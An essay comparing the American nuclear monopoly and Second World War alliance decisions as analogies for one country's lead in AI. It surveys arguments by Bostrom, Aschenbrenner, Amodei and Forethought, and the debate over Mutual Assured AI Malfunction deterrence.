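# Nuclear weapons and Second World War alliance decisions as analogies for an AI advantage

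## The question both analogies are meant to answer

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) policy disagree about what would happen to everyone else, and how they would respond, if one country or company got far ahead in AI. No one has yet had a lead that large, so much of the argument relies on historical analogies. The usual one is the atomic bomb. The United States built it in 1945, its hostile rival the Soviet Union had one four years later, and other states then had to deal with two nuclear powers. A second analogy, which writers on AI seldom use, is the choice each state faced between 1939 and 1945 about whether to enter the Second World War, and on which side.

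### The terms

Most technologies don't change the ranking of states much. The blog essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the car and the computer as examples, since every developed country now has them, regardless of who made them first. An advantage race is a contest in which getting ahead matters because of what the leader could then do to those behind. The wartime effort to build an atomic bomb before Germany did is an example, since the people who pressed for it most feared what a German bomb would do to them. The essay also credits the bomb with winning the war, which overstates its role, since Germany had surrendered two months before the first test.

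Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most mental work at least as well as skilled people. One such system could keep a firm's books, draft its contracts and write its software. Definitions differ in how much ability they require. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Hein and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is a lower standard than professional skill in every field. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. It would beat the best human generals at planning a campaign about as reliably as chess programs beat chess champions.

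In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination", a definition Mateusz quotes in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. A country that could keep disabling every rival's nuclear missiles before launch would probably have one. Being much stronger than everybody else is not enough. Mateusz points to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States was clearly the stronger side but could not keep the government it wanted in power.

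In economics, a negative externality is harm that one actor's gain does to others who had no part in it. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) gives the example of criminals who stole hacking tools that the US government had built for its own purposes, putting people around the world at risk. The US government did not intend this, so a lead can harm bystanders even without a hostile plan.

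### What an analogy carries over

In the nuclear analogy, the United States of 1945 stands for whoever leads in AI, the Soviet Union for the closest rival, and all other countries for those with no AI project of their own. The stakes are independence and, at worst, survival. Countries that were behind in 1945 could try to build a bomb, steal the plans, negotiate, or rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection, and each option has a fairly obvious counterpart in AI.

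People use these analogies to draw conclusions about AI, which is harder than mapping one case onto the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the usual form of the argument: a source S resembles a target T in certain known respects, S has some further feature Q, and therefore T also has Q or something like it. With the bomb as the source, the argument might be that a few states competed in secret over a technology of great military importance, and the leader's monopoly ended after four years, so an AI leader's monopoly will end about as soon.

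That conclusion holds only if the American monopoly ended after four years because of features that the two cases share. If it ended mainly because of Soviet spying, the AI forecast should focus on how easily a rival could steal a finished system. But if any large industrial state could have worked out the physics once it knew that a bomb was possible, secrecy matters much less, and the forecast depends on whether the rival has the computer chips and the engineers.

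An analogy can fail when the similarities it relies on don't include the cause of the thing being inferred. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it reasonable to suppose that they were inhabited too. The similarities were real, but they are not enough to produce life.

The philosopher Mary Hesse made a causal link of this kind a condition of any acceptable analogy in science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats her condition as too strict and gives a good counterexample. Pointed metal rods attracted electricity in the laboratory, so Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that they would also attract lightning. He was right, although he had only a list of twelve properties that lightning and electricity shared and no account of why any of them went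 with an attraction to points. But Franklin could repeat his laboratory trials, and there has been only one nuclear monopoly. A single case can't establish a pattern, so an argument from it depends entirely on the causal explanation. The Second World War is better in this respect, because dozens of states had to decide whether to join it.

### The two cases in outline

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build a bomb, tested the first one in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, and American aircraft dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki three days later. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, ending the four-year American nuclear monopoly. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. India, Pakistan and North Korea have held tests since then. There are now nine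 nuclear states, including Israel, which by nearly all accounts has an arsenal it does not admit to.

The war began in Europe on 1 September 1939, when Germany invaded Poland. Britain and France declared war two days later. Most other states stayed out at first and entered one at a time. Italy joined Germany in June 1940, with France close to defeat. In June 1941 Germany attacked the Soviet Union, with which it had divided Poland, and that December Japan brought in the United States by attacking Pearl Harbor. Brazil declared war on Germany and Italy in August 1942. Italy changed sides in October 1943. Turkey stayed out until February 1945, and the Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August 1945, between the two atomic bombings. Spain, Sweden and Switzerland never entered.

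### How the cases differ in form

A state that enters a war between two camps improves one camp's odds and worsens the other's, whereas a state that gets the bomb adds a danger to its rivals without making any of them safer. Suppose, for illustration, that each camp has an even chance of winning, and that a neutral country joins the Allies and raises their chance to 60 percent. Leaving draws aside, the Axis's chance falls to 40 percent. Now suppose that four countries each run a 1 percent risk of nuclear attack in a given decade, and that a hostile neighbour's new bomb doubles the risk to 2 percent for all four.

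Neither picture is exact. Britain's bomb did not endanger the United States, and it may have reassured some of Britain's allies. A new partner in a war can also be a burden, as Italy became to Germany once its campaigns in Greece and North Africa failed.

The two cases also differ in who makes the choice. A state that builds a bomb acts on its own, and other states then have to react. In the war, much depended on states outside the fighting, which could support either side or stay neutral. The nuclear case is therefore mainly evidence about how a leading state's gain affects other states, and the war mainly about how they respond.

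A lead in AI could resemble either case. If one country used its lead to build weapons that no other country could counter, its rivals would be in roughly the same position as the Soviet Union in 1945. If the leader shared the benefits with its partners, a country such as Japan or France would face choices closer to those of 1940, about which side to strengthen and what to ask for in return.

### Why the bomb gets the attention

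The nuclear comparison appears in official documents, at least in the United States. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on the security implications of trade with China, submitted its annual report on 19 November 2024, along with a *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) and a *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI companies and a national-priority rating from the defence secretary for the supplies they need. The Commission described AGI as AI that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That is much closer to superintelligence than to a system that matches skilled workers, and the two would give their owners very different leads.

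Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, made the same comparison on 28 February 2025 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project had enriched uranium. "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project," he said, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025). He added that the United States had to win this race just as it had to win the first, according to *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*, a report on the visit by the local radio station WPLN.

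On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Unlike the Commission's advice and Wright's remarks, the order has legal force, though its contents are more modest than its name suggests. It directs the Department of Energy, subject to available funding, to build a platform that combines federal data sets and supercomputers so that scientists can use AI in their research, and it does not mention AGI.

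Officials use the comparison, but it is harder to show whether it changes what they decide. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argued from the American decisions on Vietnam in 1965 that leaders use historical comparisons to decide what to do, not just to defend their decisions afterwards. The official records that would settle the point for AI are not yet open, and officials do switch between historical comparisons. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, took the space race as its model. A writer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objected that the space race had a clear finish line on the Moon and that AI has none.

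The comparison with entering a war is much rarer than the nuclear analogy. According to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, the nuclear analogy had won out over at least fifty others. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found 43 works that draw lessons from it. The 2023 survey *AI is Like…* lists 55 analogies for AI, including brains, aliens, electricity and nuclear weapons. A state's choice to enter a war is not among them, although the survey does not claim to be complete.

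The most similar proposal is probably the "entente strategy" of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. As Mateusz quotes him, Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in AI and then share the benefits with more and more countries in exchange for their support. The name recalls the alliances of 1914, and the offer resembles those warring states made to neutrals in both world wars.

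The imbalance may come partly from how people remember. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment in which people had to make a persuasive case about a new situation that had the same underlying structure as a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70 percent of them drew on the film, compared with 30 percent when the surface resemblance was low. The development of the bomb resembles that of AI on the surface, with brilliant scientists, enormous budgets and a foreign rival. A cabinet in Ankara in 1944, considering whether to declare war on Germany, looks nothing like AI development, but a country that will never build the leading AI system may be in much the same position as that cabinet.

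Either history can support a forecast about AI only by helping to answer three questions. The first is how long the lead lasts, which determines how much time its holder has to use it. The second is whom the lead harms, if anyone, since the leader's rivals and allies may fare quite differently. The third is whether those harmed can respond, by catching up, sabotaging the leader or joining forces, while that would still harm them less than giving in.

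## The view that whoever gets ahead first will dominate

One answer is that the leader would have all the time it needed, because AI would help it pull further ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes President Trump's version of this view, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The paper warns against racing but accepts that a decisive advantage could turn today's world, where no authority stands above independent states, into a hierarchy. The arguments for this view come mostly from Bostrom, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They differ on how large a lead the winner would need and what it should do with that lead.

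### Bostrom's argument from speed

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, with the leading project's head start over the next one. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks and the second project is months behind, the first will finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects go through it together and none gets an overwhelming lead.

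To estimate the gap between projects, Bostrom looks at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The follower was about 49 months behind with the atomic bomb, 36 with the hydrogen bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles that carry several warheads. The atomic bomb, which most people use as their only example, is therefore near the long end of the range, and a forecaster who started from satellites instead would expect a lead of only a few months.

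A lead of months could still be enough for one project to dominate, even if its rival is also in takeoff. Bostrom gives the example of a year-long takeoff that one project enters six months before the next. If the first nine months are slow and the last three take the AI all the way to strong superintelligence, the leader gets there in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the fast stretch. The leader could use that time to disable the rival's project for good.

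In Bostrom's account, progress becomes fast when AI takes over most of the research on AI. He treats the rate of improvement as research effort divided by the difficulty of further progress. People supply the effort at first, but later the AI supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. In his worked example, ability doubles every 18 months until the AI contributes as much as everybody else put together. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months ability has risen a thousandfold.

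Those numbers depend on the example's assumption that difficulty falls in exact proportion as the AI gets more able. If difficulty stayed constant and the AI did all the work, the same reasoning would give ordinary exponential growth, possibly very fast but with a constant doubling time. If the easy discoveries came first and the rest got harder, growth could be slower still. Bostrom offers the example as an illustration and does not rule out a slow takeoff.

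The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting in an online reading group on the book (Katja Grace, 2014, *Superintelligence 7*), agreed that a very fast change in ability could give its owner a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Short of that, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. The group also discussed an estimate that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, and Christiano pointed out that even this would leave it with a modest share of world output. That is a good objection to the idea of a small laboratory taking over, but a much weaker one if the leader is the United States, which starts with about a quarter of the world economy.

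Bostrom uses the American nuclear monopoly to consider whether a country with the means to dominate would use them. He thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage between 1945 and 1949, or at least could have got one. It could have built up its arsenal and then destroyed, or threatened to destroy, any other country's nuclear industry. It could also have traded its monopoly for a strong international authority over nuclear weapons. In 1946 it proposed something of that kind, but Stalin rejected it.

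Bostrom gives several reasons why a government might hold back. Most people won't stake everything on a gamble, even at good odds. Conspirators who seize power have to worry that a smaller group among them will then seize it from the rest. And conquest by nuclear war would have done appalling harm. He expects that last reason to weaken as technology improves, since a country that could disarm all others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, would be far more tempted to do so.

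Two members of the reading group disagreed about whether the American nuclear monopoly was decisive. One thought that a few bombs on Soviet cities, with more to follow, could have let the United States dominate the world. The other replied that the Soviet Union had already lost most of its manufacturing capacity to the Germans in 1941 and 1942, and had recovered. If the second is right, American restraint after 1945 is poor evidence about AI, because it shows only what a country does when it could not have won easily.

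### Aschenbrenner's lead of a year or two

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that added dates and a named opponent, China, to the argument. He extrapolated from growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms, and expected AI to be able to do any remote job by about 2027. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, that AI would then do AI research, and vastly superhuman systems would follow about a year later.

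In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, working on weapons day and night. He thinks they could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, and that those with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it, a situation "unseen since the advent of the atomic era".

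Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a lead is worth. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and gun sights that worked at night. He argues that a lead of "a year or two or three" on superintelligence could be just as decisive.

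A lead of two or three years becomes one of 20 or 30 if superintelligence speeds up military technology about tenfold, which is roughly the rate implied by a century of progress in under a decade. But besides having good designs, the coalition had bought its weapons in quantity and trained with them for years. A country with a brilliant drone design still has to make the drones. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would make them in factories built by other robots, so his forecast also depends on robotics advancing in time.

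The Gulf War is also a doubtful example of domination. Five weeks of bombing came before the ground attack, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition stopped once it had driven the Iraqis out of Kuwait. Saddam Hussein ruled for another twelve years. The United States removed him in 2003 but could not get the Iraq it wanted, and Mateusz counts that war, too, as a failure. The Gulf War is good evidence that better technology can win battles with few losses for the winner. It is much weaker evidence that the winner can control a country afterwards, as Bostrom's definition requires.

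Aschenbrenner recognizes that nuclear weapons are the obvious obstacle but claims that superintelligence would overcome them. Better sensors might find even the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones might sabotage missiles, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each missile that got through. Two guests interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez doubted that any government could be sure enough to try such an attack, because nobody can rehearse it on the real target. A strike that destroyed 95 percent of 600 warheads would leave 30. They thought the most likely route was hacking the networks that connect leaders to their missiles, but nobody can rehearse that on the real target either.

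*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also lists routes to dominance that don't involve missiles, such as new weapons of mass destruction and "fog-of-war machines" that would make battlefield information useless. Aschenbrenner says that no one can know which inventions would come, and that real-world constraints might slow them all down. He bases his case more on the number of researchers than on any single device. He thinks that if a billion superhuman scientists worked on such inventions, armies without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed within years.

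### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei expects AI of similar power but wants a group of democracies to hold the lead. He described this entente strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The democracies would get ahead by securing the supply of AI chips and keeping them from adversaries, and would have "robust military superiority", a phrase Mateusz quotes. They would also offer to share AI's benefits with supporters, which Amodei compared to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s US programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. He hoped that adversaries, too, would eventually do better by accepting the offer than by competing.

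In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei asks the reader to imagine that 50 million people appear somewhere in the world, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to take ten steps for every one of ours. He writes that AI might be only a year or two from building its own successor without human help. One danger he lists is that a dictator or a rogue company could use AI to gain dominant power over the whole world. He therefore accepts most of the argument that a winner could dominate.

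Amodei makes the comparison with the bomb explicit in a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), where he calls AI something "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so". He suggests that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing the US Marines of the Second World War. That is a gap of about five centuries, whereas Aschenbrenner claimed 20 or 30 years for a lead of similar length. Amodei supports his claim with a sketch of how 100 million AI workers might divide up military and scientific tasks, but he gives no calculation.

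The proposal has become more detailed. Members would share chips and chip-making machines freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would defend one another, promise not to use AI for repression, and keep full authority over their own affairs. He wrote of military superiority in 2024 and writes of mutual defence in this essay, but he still wants the coalition to contain and outcompete governments committed to repression. He writes that, ideally, the whole world would join.

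A month earlier, his company, Anthropic, had argued in *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, compared with the "at least several months" it estimated at the time. They would do this by tightening export controls on chips and cracking down on Chinese firms that train their models on the outputs of American ones. Both measures would benefit Anthropic commercially by holding back its competitors. That is a reason to check the company's estimates against other people's, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

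### Outgrowing the world without a war

A country might also come to dominate simply by getting much richer than everybody else. Aschenbrenner thinks it plausible that robots and AI could push growth to tens of percent a year, and that the leader's economy would dwarf the others within a decade at most. Take two economies that each start at 100, one growing at 30 percent a year and the other at 3 percent:

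| | Start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing 30% a year | 100 | 371 | 1,379 |
| Growing 3% a year | 100 | 116 | 134 |
| Faster economy's share of the total | 50% | 76% | 91% |

After five years the faster economy is about three times as large as the slower one, and after ten years about ten times. The country with the faster economy could then outspend the other on weapons, research and foreign aid at the same time, without breaking any treaty.

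However, no country starts with half the world economy. If the United States began with a quarter of it and grew at 30 percent a year while everyone else grew at 3, it would pass half in a little under five years and reach 90 percent after about fourteen. Other countries would have to go without the technology behind that growth the whole time, so a lead of a year or two in AI is not nearly enough by itself.

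A more careful version of the argument does not assume that only one country gets the technology. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, starts from the fact that two economies growing at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. American output is about eight times British output, and would remain so if both grew at 3 percent forever. But AI and robots would let a country turn its output into more workers, which would then produce more output. Its growth rate might then rise as its economy got larger, a pattern known as superexponential growth.

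Forethought uses the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k sets the pace of growth. Under this equation, an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. If one economy starts at 2 and another at 1, with k at 0.01, they initially grow at 2 and 1 percent a year. The first is three times as large as the second after 25 years, six times after 40 years and 51 times after 49 years. The equation gives the first economy infinite output in year 50, so it can't describe a real economy for long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same point, that a small initial lead would grow proportionally larger even if everybody followed the same path.

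Trade changes the result because countries that trade freely grow more or less as one economy. If the United States had a quarter of world output and tried to grow alone, the countries producing the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that the leader needs to start with more than half of world output. It thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States and its allies already have more than half, so a bloc like Amodei's is more likely to dominate than the United States alone.

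Copying is the harder problem. Latecomers can adopt technology without having to invent it, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. Forethought gives the example of an American AI that teaches German workers to build robots in a German factory. The American company earns a fee, but the robots are in Germany and can build more robots there. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making some of the most profitable sales in history. The group tentatively concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

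In the comments under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, one reader replied that leaks would stop once AIs did the research, because no human would know the secrets. That might stop a spy from stealing the design of the next AI model, but it would do little to protect the design of the robots in Germany, which anyone with access to the factory could take apart.

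### Gwern's question

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, accepts for the sake of argument that the United States gets AGI a year or two before China. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, he asks, "Then what?" The Chinese government would then know that AGI is possible and have every reason to build its own quickly. The United States could hack Chinese AI projects on a massive scale, bomb them, license the technology to China, or do nothing and enjoy a year of fast growth until the Chinese systems arrive. Gwern wants advocates of racing to say which of these they mean and why they believe a real government would carry it out.

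He thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked the same question once they knew that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb projects. The mathematician John von Neumann did have a plan, which was to attack the Soviet Union at once. In theory this could have preserved the monopoly, but Gwern argues that it was never going to happen, so the United States had gained a lead that it had no acceptable way to keep.

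Mateusz, too, finds that most advocates offer no advice beyond getting there first. Aschenbrenner is an exception. He writes in *Situational Awareness* that the United States should offer China a deal once it is clear the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and the spread of dangerous technology. He expects China to agree because it would know it had lost, though he admits China might try sabotage first.

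His precedent is the nuclear bargain, in which countries got help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for not building bombs. He calls this the only path that has been shown to work. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, nineteen years after the first Soviet test, and the Soviet Union helped write it. The bargain applied to countries that had no bomb and did not stop the leader's main rival from getting one, which is the problem Gwern is asking about.

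Anthropic instead says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and that the competition will go on. In its favourable scenario for 2028, the newest American models have abilities that China gets only in 2029 or 2030. In the meantime, democracies write the rules for AI, strengthen their computer defences and bargain with Beijing from a better position. This is a reasonable use of a lead of a year or two, but it is much less than domination, and the democracies would have to renew their lead with each generation of models.

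Advocates could also answer that the best use of a lead is safety. Aschenbrenner argues that a country two years ahead could pause for six months to make sure it can control its AI and still be ahead, while a country two months ahead could not. This is probably the best reply to Gwern, since it gives the extra time a purpose that doesn't depend on what China does. But the United States would still need a policy for when China catches up.

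Bostrom gives the most direct reply, which is that the follower might never catch up. If AI research speeds up as sharply as in his example, a one-year lead grows instead of shrinking, and the leader can shut down other projects at little risk. This answers the part of Gwern's question about means, but a president would still have to order an attack on a nuclear-armed country that had not attacked first. The peaceful alternative is to wait and grow, but if the leader grows 30 percent in a year while its rival grows 3 percent, its size relative to the rival increases by only 26 percent.

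### What has to be true

The leader can dominate only if its lead is large and lasts long enough to be used, and if the people in charge are willing to use it. The time needed depends on the method. Crippling a rival's computers might take weeks, replacing an army's equipment would take years even with robot factories, and outgrowing the rest of the world at the rates above would take more than a decade.

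The quick methods are also the most aggressive, so a short lead is decisive only for a government that is prepared to attack or can make others believe it is. Any other government needs a lead of many years, or a rival that agrees to a deal while it could still catch up. Amodei's coalition makes a long lead harder to keep in one respect, because the technology can spread from each new member. It may make up for this by bringing in the chip-making countries, since a rival would struggle to catch up without them.

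## The view that rivals will hold each other in check

A country that has fallen behind in AI may still be able to keep the leader from dominating it. It could rely on nuclear weapons it already has, or sabotage the leader's AI projects before they succeed. If either works, a lead in AI is worth much less than Bostrom and Aschenbrenner suppose.

### Why two nuclear states hold back

Nuclear deterrence depends on a country's ability to strike back after an enemy attacks it, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Suppose two hostile states have 200 warheads each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 90 percent of the other's. The victim would have 20 left, enough to destroy 20 cities, and hardly any war aim is worth that loss. When both sides have a second-strike capability, neither gains by attacking first, and neither has to fire early in a crisis for fear of losing its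 weapons. This is usually called mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

Mutual assured destruction depends on weapons that can survive an attack, which is why both superpowers put missiles on submarines. It also depends on neither side being able to fully protect its cities. A country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first, so in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences.

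Mutual deterrence did not exist during the American nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons before 1949, and for some years afterwards it had few bombs and no reliable way of delivering them to American cities. Mutual deterrence came with long-range missiles and missile submarines, from the late 1950s onwards.

The political scientist James Fearon explains why this changed so much in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). In earlier wars, an attacker usually had to defeat the other side's army before it could inflict mass harm on the population, but a nuclear missile flies over the army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a country like that would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack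 by a great power. Today its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion, and it has kept them even though the United States has thousands more warheads.

Nuclear states can still fight or threaten one another. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A nuclear crisis is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side with more at stake may bid higher, even if its army is much weaker.

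### Threatening the project instead of the country

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose something similar for AI. Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

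TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* largely accepts the view that whoever gets superintelligence first could dominate, and adds that a rival that lost control of it might endanger everybody, including itself. Other states would therefore have strong reasons to stop the project early. The United States and China could each threaten the other's projects. Russia, which has little chance of winning the race, could threaten both. The article compares this with the Cold War, when the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly eventually gave way to mutual assured destruction.

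The clearest trigger *Superintelligence Strategy* gives for acting against a rival is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs working this way. A state could respond first with covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. The milder steps come first so that the rival has a chance to back down.

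MAIM is partly a forecast and partly advice. Hendrycks and colleagues think states will be tempted to sabotage one another's AI projects regardless of any advice, and they want to make that less dangerous. They recommend that governments tell each other what would provoke them, build large data centres away from cities, and work towards inspections. They also advise against fortifying AI projects so heavily that no rival could stop them. The 1972 treaty similarly kept both superpowers open to retaliation.

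The resemblance to nuclear deterrence is looser than the name suggests:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts a response | A nuclear attack | Signs that a rival is close to superintelligence |
| What the response does | Destroys the attacker's cities | Disables or delays the AI project |
| What must stay intact | Enough weapons to retaliate | The means to sabotage the rival |
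| What counts as success | Nobody uses the weapons | Nobody gets superintelligence alone |

Nuclear deterrence works by punishment, since the attacker would lose far more than it hoped to gain. MAIM works mainly by denial, making the attempt likely to fail. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, accepts this difference and compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. If that comparison is right, the record of attacks on nuclear programmes is better evidence about MAIM than the long peace between the superpowers.

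### Seeing the line being crossed

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold objects that progress in AI is much harder to see than a large nuclear attack. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm can matter just as much and may leave no visible trace. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less than the leading American ones, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

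Arnold worries about both false alarms and missed threats. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud-computing service, and the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. Or the United States might miss a new design until China had already won. Spying would help, but a spy who can judge how good a rival's system is may also be able to steal it, so the rival can't tell whether the spying is meant to keep the peace or to win the race.

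Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would help. The first point is true, but a government with a declared policy of sabotage is probably more likely to act on a doubtful report than one without.

In MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but David Abecassis points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that without inspections a government doesn't know when to carry out the threat. It could instead threaten something unconnected with dangerous AI until the rival lets inspectors in, but Abecassis notes that states have good reason to resist such blackmail. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has called for an international halt to frontier AI.

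Even with perfect information, governments would have to agree on what to look for. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that nothing in AI development corresponds to a missile launch, because automation increases gradually and no single step seems worth a war. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reports a July 2026 warning from leading technologists that they might be close to automating AI research. The proposed trigger may therefore be near, and it is still unclear what would count as reaching it.

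Abecassis adds that a developer can approach the line without meaning to. A model that gets better at general programming will usually get better at AI research too, and developers can add to its abilities after training. He also thinks a recursion might run too fast for anybody to notice and respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But everybody would know if the grid went down, whereas outsiders would see no such sign if a company went from automating 80 percent of its research to 90 percent.

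Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at things that outsiders can observe, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. This line would be easier to monitor and would leave more time to respond, but it would hold back advanced AI altogether and delay its benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the inspections they propose could also support earlier lines if a recursion turned out to be too late a trigger. They disagree with him mainly about how much useful AI to give up for a wider margin of safety.

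### Whether anyone would believe the threat

The best-known criticism of MAIM comes from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization. Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither could trust its intelligence enough to start a war based on it. If they adopted MAIM anyway, they would watch each other with near-paranoia, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

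A threat that isn't credible can still be likely to start a war, because a government could dismiss it for years and then suddenly take it seriously during a crisis over Taiwan. That would be worse than if everybody had always believed the threat, because neither side would have prepared for it.

Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim of sabotage could retaliate. They interpret the 2018 American nuclear posture review to mean that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. China's leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

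In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI development is exposed to sabotage. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and the supply of the best chips depends on a few fragile links. Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the RAND commentary's charge that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", because they think those words better describe the bid for dominance.

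Part of this dispute is about how many sites an attacker would have to hit. Destroying a whole country's AI industry would mean hitting hundreds, but stopping the most advanced project might take only a few, at least while the largest models need enormous data centres, which could change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile attack, which they consider dangerously unstable.

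### After a failed attack

A nuclear state that fails to stop an attack can still punish the attacker with a second strike. But under MAIM, a state whose sabotage fails may soon face a superintelligent rival. Mazarr notes that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then prevent the attack altogether. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that an almost permanent advantage for the winner would push both sides to launch unsafe systems to be first.

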